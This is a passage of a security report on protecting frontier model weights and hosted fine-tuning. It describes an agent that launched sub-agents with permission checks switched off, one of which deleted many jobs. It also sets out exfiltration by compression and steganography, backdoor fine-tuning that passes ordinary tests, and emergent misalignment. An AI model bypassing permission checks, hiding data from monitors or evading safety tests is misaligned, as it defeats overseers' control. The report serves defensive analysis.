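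Hardware is harder to fix than a key exchange. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA noted that roots of trust and firmware signatures may be impossible to update after purchase. If attackers learned to forge a chip's signature, they could pass off a fake accelerator as genuine and receive the key to the weights. The developer might then have to replace its chips.

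### Vetting people and suppliers

Governments screen people before showing them secrets and keep checking on them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues adapt this to a private company by assigning every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's SF-86, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. The company rescreens employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at the third level have to report foreign contacts, those at the fourth have to give notice of travel, and custodians at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

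The main drawback for researchers is a loss of privacy, and some will prefer to work elsewhere. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Both questions matter because the industry recruits worldwide and has many of its laboratories in California.

Insider monitoring also has to cover software agents that act with an employee's permissions. The rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor these agents. The company believes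 the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from bypassing permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt supply chain rules almost unchanged from NIST's guidance, similar to those aircraft and medical device manufacturers use to trace parts through several layers of subcontractors. A developer would keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect hardware for counterfeit or altered parts, and write security terms that also bind subcontractors. On links between sites, it would use two encryption devices in series from different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. For researchers, the main effect would be a longer wait for new equipment. Anthropic's 2025 controls also required partners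 that hosted its models to have equivalent protections, including code review by several people and approval before deploying a model.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected checkpoint to answer medical questions. A developer with all these controls might handle the request like this.

| Step | What the control would catch | What could still get through |
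|---|---|---|
| The researcher requests access from a company laptop | An outsider with a stolen password; an employee whose job doesn't involve weights | An authorised employee with bad intentions |
| A custodian reads the reason and approves access for a few hours | A single hijacked account; a request that makes no sense | A plausible lie; an accomplice |
| Reviewers test and sign the training code | Code that copies weights somewhere unexpected | Harmful code they fail to recognise; training examples with a hidden purpose |
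| The enclave checks its list of programs and the accelerator verifies the signature | Any program altered after the review | A flaw in an approved program |
| The accelerator attests and receives the key | A fake or wrongly configured chip; a prying host administrator, if the chip isolates its own memory | A physical attack on the chip |
| The job saves the new checkpoint, encrypted, in an approved store, and access expires | A stray copy; later use of the same permission | A model that behaves badly only in situations nobody tests |

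An honest researcher gets a fine-tuned model without ever holding readable weights, but has to wait for approval and a code review before the job starts.

The approval step doesn't stop the researcher and the custodian if they are working together. If the custodian can also review and sign code, the pair can pass every human check in the table, and the chips will run whatever they sign. A developer can guard against this by barring anyone who approves access from signing code for the same job. The pair would then have to recruit a third person or get harmful code past an honest reviewer.

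It also helps if the researcher can't choose the approver, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. With 20 eligible approvers, one accomplice and random assignment, each request has a 5% chance of reaching the accomplice. Over ten requests, the chance that at least one reaches the accomplice is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A patient researcher with plenty of genuine work can wait for a request to reach the accomplice, so rotation will delay a determined pair but won't stop them.

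The pair could also do damage without copying anything. They could use legitimate fine-tuning to change the weights, submitting clean code with training examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. The draft's screening rules cover data from outside, so examples written by insiders might not be screened. To take the weights file itself, the pair would still have to get it past the enclave's egress limit or carry it out on a disk. Logs would later show who approved what, which may deter employees who plan to stay, but not someone who is about to leave the country.

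### Anthropic's 2025 controls and their successors

Anthropic combined many of these measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the announcement, it counted more than 100 security controls and described many of them, including two-person approval and allowlisting, as best practice from other security-conscious organisations. It described only its limits on outgoing data as more specific to weights. According to the longer report, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles. The report also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls among the things still to reduce, so the number of controls is weak evidence of how completely they covered the company.

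Anthropic has since stopped defining its protection by a fixed list of required controls. In its February 2026 risk report, it called the old lists "overly rigid" but kept the broader aim of being highly protected against most attempts at theft. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on a roadmap of goals and periodic risk reports. In a look back at the policy, Anthropic wrote that the standard behind its 2025 measures had proved feasible and that it had worked to improve the safeguards ever since.

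Outsiders have little information to check this against. The February report lists ten notable controls, including two-person approval, allowlisting and the hourly logins. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also lists ten, but its public version hides the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Keeping weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether two-person approval, for example, covers every route to the weights.

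As of October 2026, Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company has built prototype research environments with extreme security to test how much they would reduce productivity, but the roadmap gives no figure for the reduction. It gave less attention to the physical protection such environments would need. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would help detect a swapped or altered model.

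### The Mythos Preview contractor case

The controls on weights don't stop someone who can send the model text from using it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it has permission. They then used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was reachable for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

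The contractors were able to use the model but never got its weights. They took no customer data and did not breach Anthropic's core networks. Neither two-person approval nor attestation would have helped, because the server was entitled to hold readable weights and answered requests that came with a valid key. Anthropic still had custody of the model, so it was able to contain the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and close the route the same day.

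The case also exposed weak vendor checks. Around 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and the vendors that employed them, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable of the biological-weapons actors Anthropic worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A developer that thoroughly vets the people in charge of its weights can still let poorly vetted people use the same models through a vendor.

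Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described what may be the same incident. A group that included a worker at an Anthropic contractor had gained access to Mythos Preview and still had it at the time of the report. The group guessed where to find the model partly by using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

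## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It slows down both an intruder who has taken over a server and employees who have colluded to obtain every approval, because they still have to get the weights file out. They can read the weights inside the system, but removing them over the network takes so long that the defender has time to notice, or the model is out of date before the copy is complete.

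### Why size helps the defender

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that model weights are so large that a defender can count how much data leaves without having to understand it. Most other secrets are too small for this approach. A password takes up a few bytes, and the source code of a large program may fit in 100 megabytes, so a company can't set a cap low enough to hold them back and still send email. Conventional tools for preventing data loss instead inspect the content of outgoing traffic, looking for things like card numbers.

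The calculation is a single division:

time to leave (seconds) = file size (bits) ÷ permitted outbound rate (bits per second)

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives the times in the last row below.

| Item | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | Under a microsecond | Under a millisecond |
| Source code | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
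| One-terabyte model compressed to half size | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| One-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

The cap has to apply to the combined output of all machines inside the boundary, because a thief can split the weights among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a thief who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server may send 1 megabit per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

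A thief may be able to compress a model to much less than half its size, because they can repair the damage later with more training. A company compressing a model for its customers needs it to run efficiently straight away. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues think a 70-billion-parameter model might still work after compression to a 160th of its size, but they showed only that the restored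 weights closely matched the originals and didn't run full tests of the model itself.

At 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy out a trillion-parameter model stored at 1.15 bits per parameter in about 13 days. A developer therefore has to set the cap on outgoing data for the smallest copy worth stealing, and tests on small models don't establish how small that is for a frontier model. Making the weights harder to compress has helped little so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model this way, it raised the thief's cost by 3–10%. They also examined a proposal to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. They could undo the rearrangement of a single layer with little computation, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

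### How much of the cap a busy service needs

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that legitimate users need. Brown and colleagues imagine a text service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. The total is 3 terabytes a day, an average of 278 megabits per second with no allowance for busy hours. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in eight hours. A cap of 1 megabit per second would support only about 360,000 such users.

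Some services handle even more traffic. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that its own models processed more than 16 billion tokens a minute through direct API use, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. That total covers several models and doesn't separate input from output. If a tenth of it were output, at about 4.5 bytes per token, the outflow would be close to 1 gigabit per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in just over two hours.

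A thief usually can't use the whole cap, because customers would notice if their answers turned into noise. The remaining option is steganography, which hides data inside answers that look normal. Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 3.6 terabytes, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. The formula then gives the following times.

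| What each user receives per day | Full-size model | Model compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, a thief limited to text would have about a 0.2% chance of extracting the full-size model undetected and an 83% chance with the compressed one. The calculation favors the thief by assuming that heavier activity never makes detection more likely. The 32-fold compression would also damage the model. The differences between the rows are more useful than the exact times, and they support Brown and colleagues' advice to generate images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

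A developer can also compress the model's output before it leaves the data centre. Redwood Research proposed keeping a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected site. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, so the inner site sends only the corrections and the outer site reconstructs the full answer. Redwood Research's optimistic guess was that this would take 0.1 bits per token. The gigabit-per-second outflow estimated from Alphabet's traffic would then drop to about 2.7 megabits per second, and sending out a terabyte would take 35 days. The researcher who wrote the proposal disclaimed expertise in security but had spent some 30 to 50 hours thinking about and discussing the idea. He or she put the chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that limiting uploads would at least be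 a useful barrier at about 60%.

Experts were just as divided when RAND interviewed them for its 2024 study. Some thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The experts may have had different systems in mind, since a cap that would severely disrupt a public chatbot may hardly affect a laboratory whose model serves a few thousand researchers. RAND lists hardware-enforced output limits under SL4, so a developer can meet SL3 without them.

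### Checking what leaves

Where the cap has to be loose, the developer can check that outgoing text came from the model. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues tested, a separate trusted server runs the same model with the same seed and checks whether each token is one the model would have chosen. A model can process finished text in parallel, typically three to ten times faster than it generates text, so checking takes fewer computing resources than writing.

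The match is never perfect, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and a thief can hide data in those differences. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic a thief could use to below 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

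Running such checks on every answer for months would eventually produce false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that accumulates evidence from one answer to the next while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. Across four models, it quickly caught thieves who ignored the seed. Some who used the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 responses in the trial. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or a handful of long answers.

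### Weight enclaves and Anthropic's limits

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network with no public users or outside connections, which avoids the problem of public traffic. Within that network, weight enclaves hold the models and every system that needs direct access to them, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave each enclave. Unlike a software limit, which an administrator can change, the cap still holds if an intruder controls the software and nobody has noticed.

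The cap appears under SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, which also requires exfiltration tests at intervals the organisation chooses. A team could, for example, try to send out a dummy file as large as the model and time the transfer. RAND's SL4 list likewise includes manual and automated attempts to remove the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues' design requires the protected model to be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, they call for other controls. They suggest several ways to keep outputs small, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could run the experiment. The draft doesn't yet give a number for the cap on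 outgoing data.

Limiting outbound data affects training across several sites the most, because large transfers between enclaves have to go by encrypted disk instead of over a network. In a common form of distributed training, each site has its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their updates after every step, often within seconds. An update contains one number per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. A daily courier would allow one exchange a day instead of thousands, so developers would need a training method that works with far fewer exchanges. Someone would also have to guard each disk of weights in transit, since it is a copy outside the enclave.

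In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress controls for systems that serve customers and researchers, a much less isolated setting. It did not publish the rate at which data can leave. The controls work partly as an alarm, because unusual outbound traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, so in 2025 it did not claim to have reached that point. It said an immediate benefit was that setting limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems.

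### Adapters fit under the cap

Some derivatives fail the SL5 draft's condition because they are small. For example, a rank-16 adapter for one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models might change two matrices in the attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) in each of the model's 80 layers. If one matrix is 8,192 by 8,192 and the other is 8,192 by 1,024, the adapter needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) parameters for the first and 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) for the second, or 409,600 per layer. The whole adapter then has about 33 million parameters and takes up 66 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

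At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out the adapter in about nine minutes and the 140-gigabyte base model in 13 days. Making the adapter take even one month would require a cap of around 200 bits per second. That is about four words of uncompressed text a second, or enough for one person reading at normal speed.

A stolen adapter is useful only to someone who has the base model. Anyone can download Llama, so a company that has fine-tuned it on confidential work can't rely on an egress limit to protect the adapter. If the base model is secret, an egress limit that keeps the large base file from leaving also protects the adapter, until someone steals the base. After that, the thief can take each new adapter for that base in minutes. Developers should therefore encrypt valuable adapters and tightly restrict who can read them, as they would with passwords or source code.

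### Distillation copies capability without the file

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. This doesn't require any weights to leave. It is an ordinary technique that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also use it without permission, and an egress limit won't stop that because it has to let the teacher's answers through.

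Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes large campaigns of this kind to Chinese companies. The observation periods differ, so the daily averages in the last column, calculated from Anthropic's totals, make a fairer comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
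| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Even the largest campaign, Alibaba's, would add little to a service's outgoing traffic. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long, that would be about 13.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the daily traffic in Brown and colleagues' hypothetical service. The campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, so each made fewer than 860 requests a day on average. RAND's SL3 list recommends limiting how many requests can use the same credentials, but spreading requests across thousands of accounts weakens such a limit.

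The totals overstate how much training data the companies gained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals come from Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with these companies.

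A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects. If the student's developer then publishes the student's weights, then even without a theft of the original weights, anyone can download some of the capabilities the original developer was protecting.

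Anthropic's defences target accounts and answers rather than bandwidth. The company tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, requires some users to prove their identity, and shows a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures can work, but they may also drive extractors to less protected models. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable after Anthropic's safeguards interfered, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

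Other American developers report similar attacks. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has been drawing attention to them since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on them in 2026.

It is much less clear how far distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Anthropic's counts measure how much text the companies took, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a substantial effect plausible. Showing that distillation was the main cause would require comparing one of the Chinese models with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only the company that trained the model could do.

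## Letting customers fine-tune without handing over the weights

A company that wants a model to use its terminology or sort its documents can fine-tune it through a provider's service without receiving the weights. Ordinary change control suits this arrangement well because the provider can refuse a change before it takes effect or undo it afterwards.

### The sequence and its counterparts

A careful provider would take the following steps.

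| Step | What the provider does | Counterpart in change control |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Confirms who is asking and why | Checking that the requester may ask for the change |
| Screen the data | Looks for harmful training examples | Reviewing the proposed change |
| Train in isolation | Keeps the job away from other customers' data and models | Building the change outside the live system |
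| Evaluate | Runs the same tests on the derivative and the base model | Regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken what worked before |
| Approve | Releases the derivative only if it passes | Sign-off before release |
| Serve behind filters | Checks requests and answers with separate software | Backup protection against faults the tests missed |
| Monitor | Looks for patterns of misuse | Review after release |
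| Revoke | Disables the derivative or the account | Rollback to the previous version |

The comparison is weakest at data screening. A software reviewer can read a programmer's proposed changes, but nobody can understand a change to billions of weights by reading it. The provider can instead inspect the training examples beforehand or measure the model's behaviour afterwards. Experiments since 2023 have found that the examples are a poor guide to how the model will behave.

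### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

The best-known experiment is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, without access to its weights, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

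| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless-looking examples meant to weaken refusals (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
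| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset used its own standing instructions to the model. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised a few bad answers. The companies had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues concluded that this training had changed the models only superficially.

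The ordinary datasets matter more to an honest customer because training on them can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a business that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and assumes that the original safeguards still work. Departing from the recommended training settings generally made the accidental loss of safeguards worse, which is one reason for a provider to control those settings itself.

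These exact rates are out of date, because both models are old and Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publication so that it could improve its checks. But researchers have continued to find accidental losses of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Their safety scores often changed when the researchers repeated the test or changed the random seed used in training, a problem they had to examine before they could judge any remedy. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the unintended loss "accidental tampering" and include fine-tuning on harmless data in their standard set of tests.

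### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. Some of the models gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class, the effect largely disappeared. The code was the same in both datasets, so a filter that examined only the code could not have told them apart.

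Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later tried to explain when this happens in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that the damage is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one test question normally and another badly. None of the learning schedules they tried clearly improved broad behaviour without worsening performance on the narrow task, so a provider can't count on a gentler schedule to prevent the problem. A model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict its scores afterwards. If this holds for other models, it could help a provider choose which questions to test most heavily.

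The training data doesn't have to be about anything dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper titled *Aesthetic preferences can cause emergent misalignment*. An ordinary content filter would not reject examples for expressing a taste in art.

### What testing and filtering add

An attacker can also deliberately make harmful training data look harmless. In 2023, most screening tools missed even openly harmful data. Of 100 harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' training data, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17, and two other tools flagged four and six. OpenAI's own check on fine-tuning data stopped none of the examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to apply the usage policies, so much better screening was already possible. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged any of the ten examples designed to look harmless. Screening stops careless attackers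 and obvious mistakes, but a dataset that passes doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model will be safe.

Testing the finished derivative catches a loss of safeguards whatever caused it. The comparison with the base model needs enough questions to separate a real decline from chance. Suppose the base model fails 2% of harmful requests and the derivative fails 4%. If n is the number of requests and the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

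√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ n)

With 330 requests this is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the two-point decline. With 3,300 requests it is about 0.4 points, and the decline is clear. Results also vary between training runs on the same data, so the provider has to test the exact checkpoint it will serve.

More test questions won't help if the fine-tuned model misbehaves only when a user includes a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% in the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% with the phrase. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker may use innocuous-looking data to produce a model that also passes its tests.

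A filter on requests and answers gives the provider another chance to catch such a model. The filter runs outside the weights, so fine-tuning can't remove it. It checks what users actually send, including the secret phrase, and what the model answers. It will still miss some harmful answers, particularly when each one looks harmless by itself.

The provider can also add examples of proper refusals to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 left it at 22.1%. All of these fine-tuned models remained less safe than the original. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require central control of the process, which a hosting provider has.

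### What OpenAI, Google and the cloud hosts document

OpenAI tests every model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples. No category is specifically for biological weapons or hacking, though "illicit" could cover both. OpenAI tells customers which categories failed, which helps them fix their datasets but also gives anyone trying to evade the tests feedback for the next attempt.

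Customers can find these tests unpredictable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from January 2026, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed before was now failing with the same settings and seed. A reply credited an OpenAI update with fixing the problem. One report is weak evidence, but providers should record changes to their tests as carefully as changes to their models.

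Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models in its own cloud, screens customers' training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, then tests the finished model in simulated conversations, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Customers can't alter the thresholds. The evaluations run in private workspaces, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects the customer's data but leaves investigators little to examine if a derivative later causes harm. Checkpoints saved when a customer pauses a job also need a safety evaluation before deployment, so customers can't avoid the final test by deploying a checkpoint instead.

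As of June 2026, Microsoft also let customers use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 by invitation only. This method trains the model by grading its answers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on automated monitoring. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS may use classifiers to check the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models, and it may suspend customers who don't respond to questions about possible violations. It may also bill customers for fine-tuning jobs that fail because the model's responses conflict with the model developer's terms. Developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains, so they depend on AWS to notice misuse. An August 2026 version of the abuse detection page provides for keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30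 days, which gives AWS more evidence for those models.

Google's instructions have no comparable approval step. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, evaluation after training is optional, and the sample code scores the model's fluency. The steps don't require the tuned model to pass a safety test, though Google may run checks that it doesn't describe there. Google does filter outputs, and customers can't configure some of the filters. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. If Google applies them to tuned models in the same way, they would still work after fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals.

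Revocation is the step that hosting makes easiest. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Each fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a customer who fine-tunes it at the last moment will normally have little more than a week to use the result. According to Tessl, OpenAI told developers it was closing the platform because newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure.

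A developer whose models are also hosted by a partner can't fully revoke access to them without that partner. In February 2026, davevoutila wrote on Microsoft's blog that existing customers could keep fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, but only through Microsoft (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Customers may also be able to cut off access themselves. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, customers who encrypt a fine-tuned copy with their own key on Amazon's service can withdraw the key, after which Amazon can no longer use the model.

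### Agreeing changes in advance

A full human review of every fine-tuning job would be slow, and most jobs are routine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, because makers wanted to retrain them often and each significant change could require a new application. A law passed in December 2022 lets makers get planned changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for these changes should contain, and the agency reissued it in August 2025.

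A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker has to set the pass criteria before making a change. It then doesn't need another application to release a change that follows the plan. Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must be specific and testable and stay within the device's intended use.

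A provider could agree a similar plan with each customer. For an insurance company that wants help with claims, it might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Adapters that sort claims, summarise them or apply the company's style |
| Data | Up to 20,000 of the company's past claims, with personal details removed; the provider adds refusal examples |
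| Training | The provider's fixed settings, always starting from the same base model |
| Tests | Harmful requests, with at most a one-point rise in failures over the base model; open-ended questions unrelated to insurance; claims from offices that supplied no training data |
| Release | A small group of employees first, with the previous version ready to restore |
| Risks | Wrongly rejected claims, leaked customer details, weaker refusals |
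| Changes that need a new review | A new purpose, data source or base model |

The unrelated questions test for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in other areas. Restricting customers to a list of permitted topics doesn't prevent this.

The FDA also has a rule against gradual drift. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, the comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes made under that device's plan. Fine-tuning needs the same rule, with every round compared with the original base model, because OpenAI's service accepts an already fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job. If each of five rounds were compared only with the round before, and could add one percentage point to its failure rate, the last model could be five points worse than the original without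 ever failing a test.

A medical device has a stated intended use, and its maker both writes the plan for a change and carries it out. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, and the customer chooses the training examples, so the provider needs broader tests than a device maker and has to run them itself.

### Sealed machines at a customer's site

Some customers, such as a defence ministry or a hospital, may not be allowed to send their data to a provider. A developer could instead install a sealed machine on their premises and send it encrypted weights, releasing the key only after the machine passes attestation. If the hardware works as intended, the customer can't read or copy the weights.

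The customer could still adapt the model using signed programs from the developer, which would screen the customer's data, train an adapter and test it inside the sealed part of the machine. The customer would choose the examples but couldn't edit the base weights, the tests or the filters. The machine should also reject adapters trained elsewhere, because the customer could otherwise skip the tests by loading one. Only the pass-or-fail result would need to leave the building, much like the "deployable" or "not deployable" record that Microsoft keeps, so the developer would never see the data.

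If the customer's machine is online, the developer can shut off the model by refusing to release the key at the next check. An isolated machine needs a licence that expires and a clock that the customer can't turn back. With a 30-day licence, a customer who starts misusing the model the day after a renewal can continue for another 29 days. A shorter licence reduces that time but makes it more likely that a missed renewal will leave a hospital without a tool it depends on. The developer also can't monitor an isolated machine from outside, so it may not learn of the misuse until someone reports it.

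None of this helps if the customer extracts readable weights from the hardware. The risk is greater than in a guarded data centre because the customer can spend months alone with the machine. Thiergart and colleagues noted that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Until those guarantees cover physical attacks, a developer should put a model on a customer's premises only if it trusts the customer not to attack the machine or could tolerate losing the weights.

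## What it costs an outsider to fine-tune away safeguards

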